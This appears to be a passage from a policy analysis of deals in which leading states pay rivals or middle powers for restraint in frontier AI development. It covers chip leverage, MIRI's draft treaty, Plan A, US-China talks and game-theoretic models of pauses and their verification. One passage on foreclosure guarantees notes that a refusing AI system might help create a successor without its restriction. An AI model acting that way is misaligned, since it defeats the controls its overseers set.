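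Both plans rely on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state that lost access to these chips would have few other places to buy them, unless China's chip industry catches up.

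Cutting off a state's supply of chips takes longer to hurt it than cutting off its access to models. Suppose a state receives the same number of chips every year and each lasts five years. A year after deliveries stop, it still has 80 percent of its chips, and after two years it has 60 percent. It could use that time to train its own model, though its rivals would be using newer chips. The payer could avoid this by renting out computing power from data centers in its own territory, but the other state would have to trust it not to switch them off.

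### Income and a share in control

Governments could also share the money that AI earns. Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. The payer can stop cash transfers at any time, but it would have to seize or freeze company shares to take them back.

Stafford and Trager found that cash deals can break down as the payer pulls ahead. A share of AI income would at least grow with the payer's success, so the rival would have more to lose by cheating. But the payer could still be tempted to stop paying.

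Control is a larger concession, because a state that takes part in decisions can influence what the payer builds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals for AI treaties, some of which include joint control. Most of the proposals set a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest is half the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

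Several of these proposals would allow training above a set compute limit only in a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge proposes one for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and a ban on any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the limit for theirs at 10²⁴. Every country, including the leader, would give up national training above the limit in return for a part in the joint project. The leader would give up the most, since it has the most to contribute.

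Belfield also describes a smaller version in which the United States and its allies train frontier models together at secure sites. An ally would get a share in a project it could not afford alone, and would presumably have less reason to start its own. Agreements with adversaries come only in the last phase of this plan.

### Offers to China

A threat to withhold chips gives the payer less leverage over China, which already has frontier developers and is building its own chip industry. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join Chips for Peace, but says China would seriously weaken the plan if it became self-sufficient in chips and stayed outside.

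In Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing deal, only the state that is behind holds back. Under the more detailed plans for China, each country would hold back in exchange for the other doing the same.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published one such plan in November 2025. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a halt that the United States and China would lead and that might last for decades. Its main restrictions are:

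- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
- Training above 10²² operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site.
- Researchers must stop work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

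People could keep using existing AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its users could presumably continue to use it, but its developer could not train another model on that scale.

The United States would give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback, and China would give up the chance to overtake it. The two countries would start as the only members of a council that decides unanimously, so each would have a veto.

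In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council could order closer monitoring, make a violator surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions, and states could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against a project working toward superintelligence. Either power could presumably block a council finding against itself, so each would mainly fear what the other might do alone.

States that used force against an AI project would have to stop once the project did. This is the closest the draft comes to a promise of non-aggression, and it covers only attacks over AI. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible reward for joining, but the summary contains no promise to defend members. Governments might want a stronger guarantee, since Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and NATO attacked it in 2011.

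A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to help remove its own capacity to pursue superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. Finke also assumes that members may have no way to switch off each other's chips, in which case the risk to their reputations would be their main reason to comply.

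In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI proposes giving those that join access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, and giving poorer members technical help and money toward their costs. States that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and could face trade restrictions.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents a different scheme, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

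Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the exchange. The two countries would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centers that both could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI capability at about the level of the most brilliant people and spend roughly ten years making sure that more powerful systems would be safe.

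Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in AI, and China would get an enforced tie in a race it was losing. China would keep building AI, but no faster than the United States. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario according to which falling behind becomes scarier as AI becomes more powerful.

If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began, perhaps with switches built into the rival's data centers or by attacking data centers the rival had agreed to put in third countries. That would undo much of what either side had gained under the deal, a stronger remedy than any nuclear bargain offered the side that paid.

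According to the critique, such a drastic penalty is no use for ordinary disagreements, which Plan A has no procedure for settling. In one episode set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a Chinese method that would let AI systems learn on the job. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban on both sides. One of the plan's creators replied that governments would have to muddle through such cases, but that this would still be better than no deal.

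The critique also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. This objection is harder to answer, because a government is unlikely to sacrifice its own data centers over a disputed violation.

In Plan A, other countries would follow the same rules without a real vote. In return they would get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates.

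The table compares the four main plans.

| Plan | What the payer gives | What the other side gives up | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Leading states share models, computing capacity and money | Frontier AI that does not meet common safety standards | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states allow exports of advanced chips | Unregulated frontier training | Loss of chip imports |
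| MIRI's draft | The United States and China each stop if the other does | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research toward superintelligence | Anything from closer monitoring to military force |
| Plan A | The United States gives up its lead over China | Progress beyond a shared limit that rises over time | Destruction of computing power on both sides |

### What governments have done with chips

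No government has publicly offered another country access to AI in return for not building its own frontier systems. Governments have traded chips for other things, such as security measures and investment.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, eighteen countries kept unrestricted access to advanced chips, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban. The remaining countries had to meet complex conditions, and the rule capped how many chips most of them could import. The cap would have made frontier training harder for them, but the rule offered them nothing in return for agreeing not to attempt it.

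The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect. The Carnegie Endowment then recommended keeping some system of country groups and using chips as leverage to make deals with countries that might otherwise side with China. The United States had a lot of leverage because, by a later Carnegie count, it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters that month.

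The clearest examples of such deals are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a very large data center complex in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to keep American chips from reaching others and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. That November, the United States approved chip sales to state-backed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

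These deals do not require the Gulf states to stop developing AI, and the Emirates has continued to release its own models. CNAS came closer to proposing a restraint deal when it recommended safeguards to ensure that neither Gulf country overtakes the United States in computing power. That limit would still allow them to train frontier models.

Washington has also allowed chip sales to China in exchange for money. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The chips were powerful enough to help Chinese developers, and the United States did not ask for limits on what those developers trained.

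An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Washington could offer these licenses as a concession, granting them only to companies that stay below a training limit and not renewing them after a violation. It has not publicly offered to do so.

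China makes offers of its own, mainly to developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and said China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of these models was about three months behind the best American models available to the public. China does not ask the countries that use its companies' models to stop building AI.

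O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese aid that came with fewer conditions. In the running example, the builder wants an extra 0.10 a year for restraint. Access to American models worth 0.10 would be enough if breaking the deal ended that access. But if a free Chinese model would provide 0.07 of the same benefit whether or not the builder kept the deal, the builder would lose only 0.03 by breaking it. The payer would have to make up the other 0.07 with something else.

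### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their meetings in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November.

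Such a channel could make either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. MIRI includes secure channels between officials as an early step toward its proposed agreement, but also expects the two countries to notify each other of major training runs, which neither country has announced it will do.

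Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if both sides comply, they remain free to develop AI, because the understanding restricts only how they use it.

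The two governments exchanged concessions on trade in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reported that the talks covered about $60 billion in tariff cuts and larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods. The new chip rule took effect the same day. Neither government has reported an offer to ease chip controls in return for limits on Chinese AI.

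## Whether a rival would accept such an offer for AI

A government offered chips, money or anything else for restraint would compare the offer with building its own frontier AI. In the nuclear models, that comparison depends on how much the weapon would strengthen the builder, what it would cost, whether the payer would notice it being built, and whether each side would keep its promises. China would weigh these factors very differently from a middle power (here, a rich state without a frontier program).

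### What a middle power would want

A finished bomb stays useful for decades with some maintenance, but a frontier AI model falls behind within months. A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips and training new models. In the running example, the builder spends 0.9 once and wants at least 0.30 a year not to build. If it also had to spend 0.10 a year to keep up, it would accept 0.20, which it already gets because of its present strength. It would then gain nothing by building, so the payer would not have to offer it anything for restraint.

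Many middle powers are probably in this position. They import their advanced chips, and a model well behind the best would add little to their bargaining strength. Some may still want their own AI because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. For these states, reliable access probably matters more than the size of any payment.

### What China would want

Chinese companies already train advanced models and have spent much of the build cost, so a deal with China would save less of it. In the running example, the payer makes no offer once the remaining cost falls below 0.36. The two countries would need to gain something else from a deal, such as avoiding a conflict or an accident that would hurt both.

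How much China expects to gain from building frontier AI depends on what its leaders think the technology can do. If they mainly expect economic growth, they could get some of it by buying access to foreign models. If they expect AI to decide who dominates the world, almost no offer would be enough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, China may accept a modest offer, but the United States might be making concessions for restraint it would get anyway. A very large offer could also persuade Chinese leaders that superintelligence is worth having.

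China is close enough behind in AI to hope to win. Raschka estimates a three-month gap from benchmark scores, which leave out unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. A three-month gap may be small enough that the builder in Stafford and Trager's model would refuse to stop.

### Why the leader's promise is the hardest part

If the payer's lead in AI became decisive, the builder could no longer threaten to build, and the payer would have no reason to go on sharing.

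The running example can include this danger by adding a yearly chance that the payer's lead becomes decisive. If that happens, the payer takes the whole good and stops paying, unless the builder already has frontier AI of its own.

| Yearly chance of a decisive lead | Lowest price of restraint | Most the payer would give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
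| 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The payer can offer more as the danger grows, because it expects to gain what the builder would lose. But no yearly payment suits both sides if the builder's chance of gaining a decisive lead is above one in six per year, which means an average wait of less than six years. Even if the chance is 10 percent per year, the payer would have to hand over nearly two-thirds of the good every year, which few governments would do.

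This danger has less effect on a middle power's decision. If its own program would be too far behind to protect it, the country would face the same danger whether or not it built.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest making the bargain before it is clear who will win the race. The United States and China could agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both states should want this, they argue, because each would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything.

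Both options give the same share on average, so the argument works only if the first fifth is worth more to a state than each later fifth. Suppose the value of a share grows with its square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. If the whole is worth 1, the sure fifth is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Such a state would give up its chance of winning for a promised fifth even if it thought there was only a 45 percent chance that the winner would deliver it.

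This assumption is reasonable for wealth, since a fifth of an enormous economy could make a whole country rich. It is less reasonable for power, because a government that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival may prefer the gamble.

Although both sides have a reason to make the promise early, the agreement gives the winner no reason to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and call credible commitments of this kind very challenging, but they hope that AI might help with them. Their agreement would not stop either country from racing, although each would have less to fear from losing.

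### How a leader might make its restraint believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a narrower promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival. They identify two reasons why its present conduct is weak evidence that it would keep this promise. In the power-shift problem, AI changes the country's incentives, so a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer. In the type-shift problem, the country's aims change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts those already there.

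They consider four costly signals, which are ways for a state to back up its words by accepting a cost:

- Tying hands means making a promise that would be costly to break, such as a public vow. A dominant state might no longer care about its reputation.
- A sunk cost is money spent now to show good intentions. An aggressive leader would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.
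- Installment costs fall due later whatever the leader does, so an aggressive leader would accept them for the same reason.
- A reducible cost is one that the leader gets back by keeping its word.

In Patell and Guest's formal model, a vow restrains an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance, a condition that is very hard to meet. They think reducible costs are among the more promising signals. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once to keep them. For the vow to hold, it would need to place enough chips abroad to outweigh the gains from dominance, which may be more than any American government would agree to.

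A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the feared action very difficult or impossible. The leader might build only AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would have to check that no secret systems existed. Even a system that refused such requests might help create a successor without that restriction.

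These measures work better for a promise not to attack than for a promise to share. An AI system that refuses to plan an invasion does not make its owner keep sending money or chips, though a host country could also hold assets as security against missed payments.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of the leader's power. Such a rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the Americans would use it to destroy their rivals. If attacking now would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being crushed later, it will not attack as long as it puts the chance of being crushed at 20 percent or less. A rival that is certain the United States will become dominant must therefore believe that American restraint is at least 80 percent likely in order to hold off. If it thinks dominance is only 25 percent likely, a 20 percent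 chance of restraint is enough.

The same doubt would reduce the concessions needed for a restraint deal. It has good grounds, since Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, or that spying would soon erase any lead. But further AI progress may weaken this doubt, which is another reason to negotiate early.

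### Why the rival's promise weakens with time

A rival can also break its promise, so the payer needs to see what the rival is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that countries can probably see each other's projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

The chips could do some of the checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip that could prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. Rivals would need to trust the design, so each bloc might supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. International staff would also watch the factories. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one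 of 1,000 tampered devices.

This could reveal less than letting inspectors walk through a data center, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would work better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a finished model, because a thief might need to break only one device.

A pause can become harder to sustain over time, even if monitoring stays equally good. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI but keep doing safety research and adding computing power. If the follower starts cheating later in the pause, it has more computing power and closes the same gap faster. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and resume improving its own AI.

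In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. After a one-year pause it would need 8.6 months, and after a two-year pause 5.7 months. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the two countries need.

Each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from a race. Monitoring therefore has to catch a cheat in time in only about 32 percent of cases for cheating to be worth no more, on average, than keeping the pause. Once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, even this much monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. That happens at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause.

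| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

These dates depend on Gan's choices for the value of each outcome, the cost of monitoring, a doubling of computing power every six months, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond to cheating by the leader. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The result also holds only if a temporary lead is valuable, because in this calibration a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader but still finish behind it.

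The dates are less reliable than the general point that a fixed gap gives less protection as computing power grows. A pause that also limited new chips would therefore last longer.

A smaller gap makes a pause harder to start. By Gan's simplified formula, a follower three months behind that learned just as much from the leader would catch up in about six months, less than the 6.9 months the example requires. If Raschka's figure describes the real gap with China, a pause would need cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

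A concession could help a pause last. In one variation, the leader would get 55 percent of control in an open race instead of 50. The follower then gains less from the pause, which can hold only until month 10.8. If the leader promised the follower a payment of 0.2 for complying to the end, the pause could hold until about month 19. The payment is only about a twelfth of what the follower gets from complying, but the follower would have to trust the leader to pay.

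### Whether cutting off access makes a deal cheaper

Export controls make frontier AI more expensive to build, so a rival should accept a smaller concession in return for restraint. But the controls also show the rival how much it depends on a supplier that may be hostile.

Suppose access to American technology is worth 0.10 a year to the builder, and a builder with its own frontier AI would get the same benefit without American help. If the builder is sure it would never lose access while it kept the deal, it wants 0.30 a year on top of the access. If it expects to lose access half the time, it wants 0.35. If it expects to lose access more than 60 percent of the time, it wants more than the 0.36 that the payer would give. Washington has changed its chip rules several times since January 2025, so China could reasonably expect further cut-offs.

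In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. By this measure, protecting secrets delays the follower more than restricting chips does.

The benefit can disappear if the follower replaces what it loses with its own research. If it keeps its original speed while the share of its progress that comes from the leader falls from 81 to 41 percent, it needs only 7.6 months to catch up, and the pause can hold only until month 2.5. This is because the follower's own research doesn't slow as the gap closes, as learning from a paused leader does. Controls are therefore most useful to a payer that makes a deal before its rival has found substitutes. Export controls slowed Iran's enrichment program, but Iran ended up with an industry that no foreign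 supplier could shut down.

### When the danger itself restrains both sides

A state may hold back without being offered concessions if it thinks going ahead would probably ruin it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI developers and a level of safety that rises steadily. If either developer advances beyond that level, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. The model describes firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

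The numbers below are for a case in which racing raises a developer's own profits at 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 40 percent a year. Safety advances half as fast as a racing developer does, and both developers discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The risk is the same however far they go beyond the safe level. The last column shows how long each developer could hide new capabilities before pacing broke down.

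| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level | What the two developers can settle into | Longest delay before new capabilities become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing | None |
| 11% | Racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 20 months |
| Above 30% | Pacing, because all-out racing is no longer stable if progress is visible | Any |

Below 10 percent, both developers prefer the race, so neither could gain by paying the other enough to stop. Between 10 and 30 percent, both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. They need evidence about each other's intentions and progress more than payment. Above 30 percent, each has its own reason to slow down. Payment is therefore of little use between equal rivals that see the same danger.

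*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how a gap between rivals can change this. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in that paper, study a moratorium on superintelligence, in which each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe. They find four possible outcomes:

- Both pause because the danger is so great.
- Both race because each fears a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
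- Both would rather pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind races to overtake it.

A pause is more attractive when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and when the prize for winning is smaller. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence that a government would stop building.

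### The case for and against a buyout

Payment helps most when the leader would pause but the state behind would not. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix show how small a payment might be enough. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both states act alike. Suppose also that a safe victory is worth 1 and that each state loses 1 in a catastrophe.

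If the leader pauses, the state behind gets 0.27 by pausing too and 0.31 by racing, so a payment of 0.04 would be enough to stop it from racing. The leader's value would rise from 0.50 to 0.73, so it could offer several times that payment and still gain. The payment needed would be small because racing endangers both states while only slightly improving the weaker one's prospects.

This calculation leaves out the hardest problem, which is whether the leader would pay after winning, because it assumes the states choose only once. Paying beforehand would not help, because a lump sum gives the other state no reason to stop. Chips would be an especially bad advance payment because the recipient could use them for training. Access to models on the payer's own computers is safer for the payer but less reassuring to the recipient.

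China would probably refuse to stop building frontier AI unilaterally in return for American payments, even generous ones. It might accept limits that also bound the United States, with an added payment to balance what each side gave up. Middle powers have less to lose and would probably accept modest terms, although many would have held back without them.

The risk that other states will threaten to build in order to be paid is more serious with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Few states built enrichment plants just to bargain with them, but a large data center can earn money from ordinary business and also let its owner threaten to start a frontier program. Many more states could make that threat than could carry it out, so a payer would do better to offer middle powers the same terms whether or not they threaten to build.

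A successful bargain between the United States and China could also make other states' threats to build more believable. Middle powers gain little from building partly because the frontier keeps advancing. If the two leaders stopped, a third state could catch up once and stay level without spending the extra 0.10 a year that a moving frontier requires. The price of its restraint would rise from 0.20 back to 0.30, and the leaders would have to pay or threaten states that had previously held back without payment.
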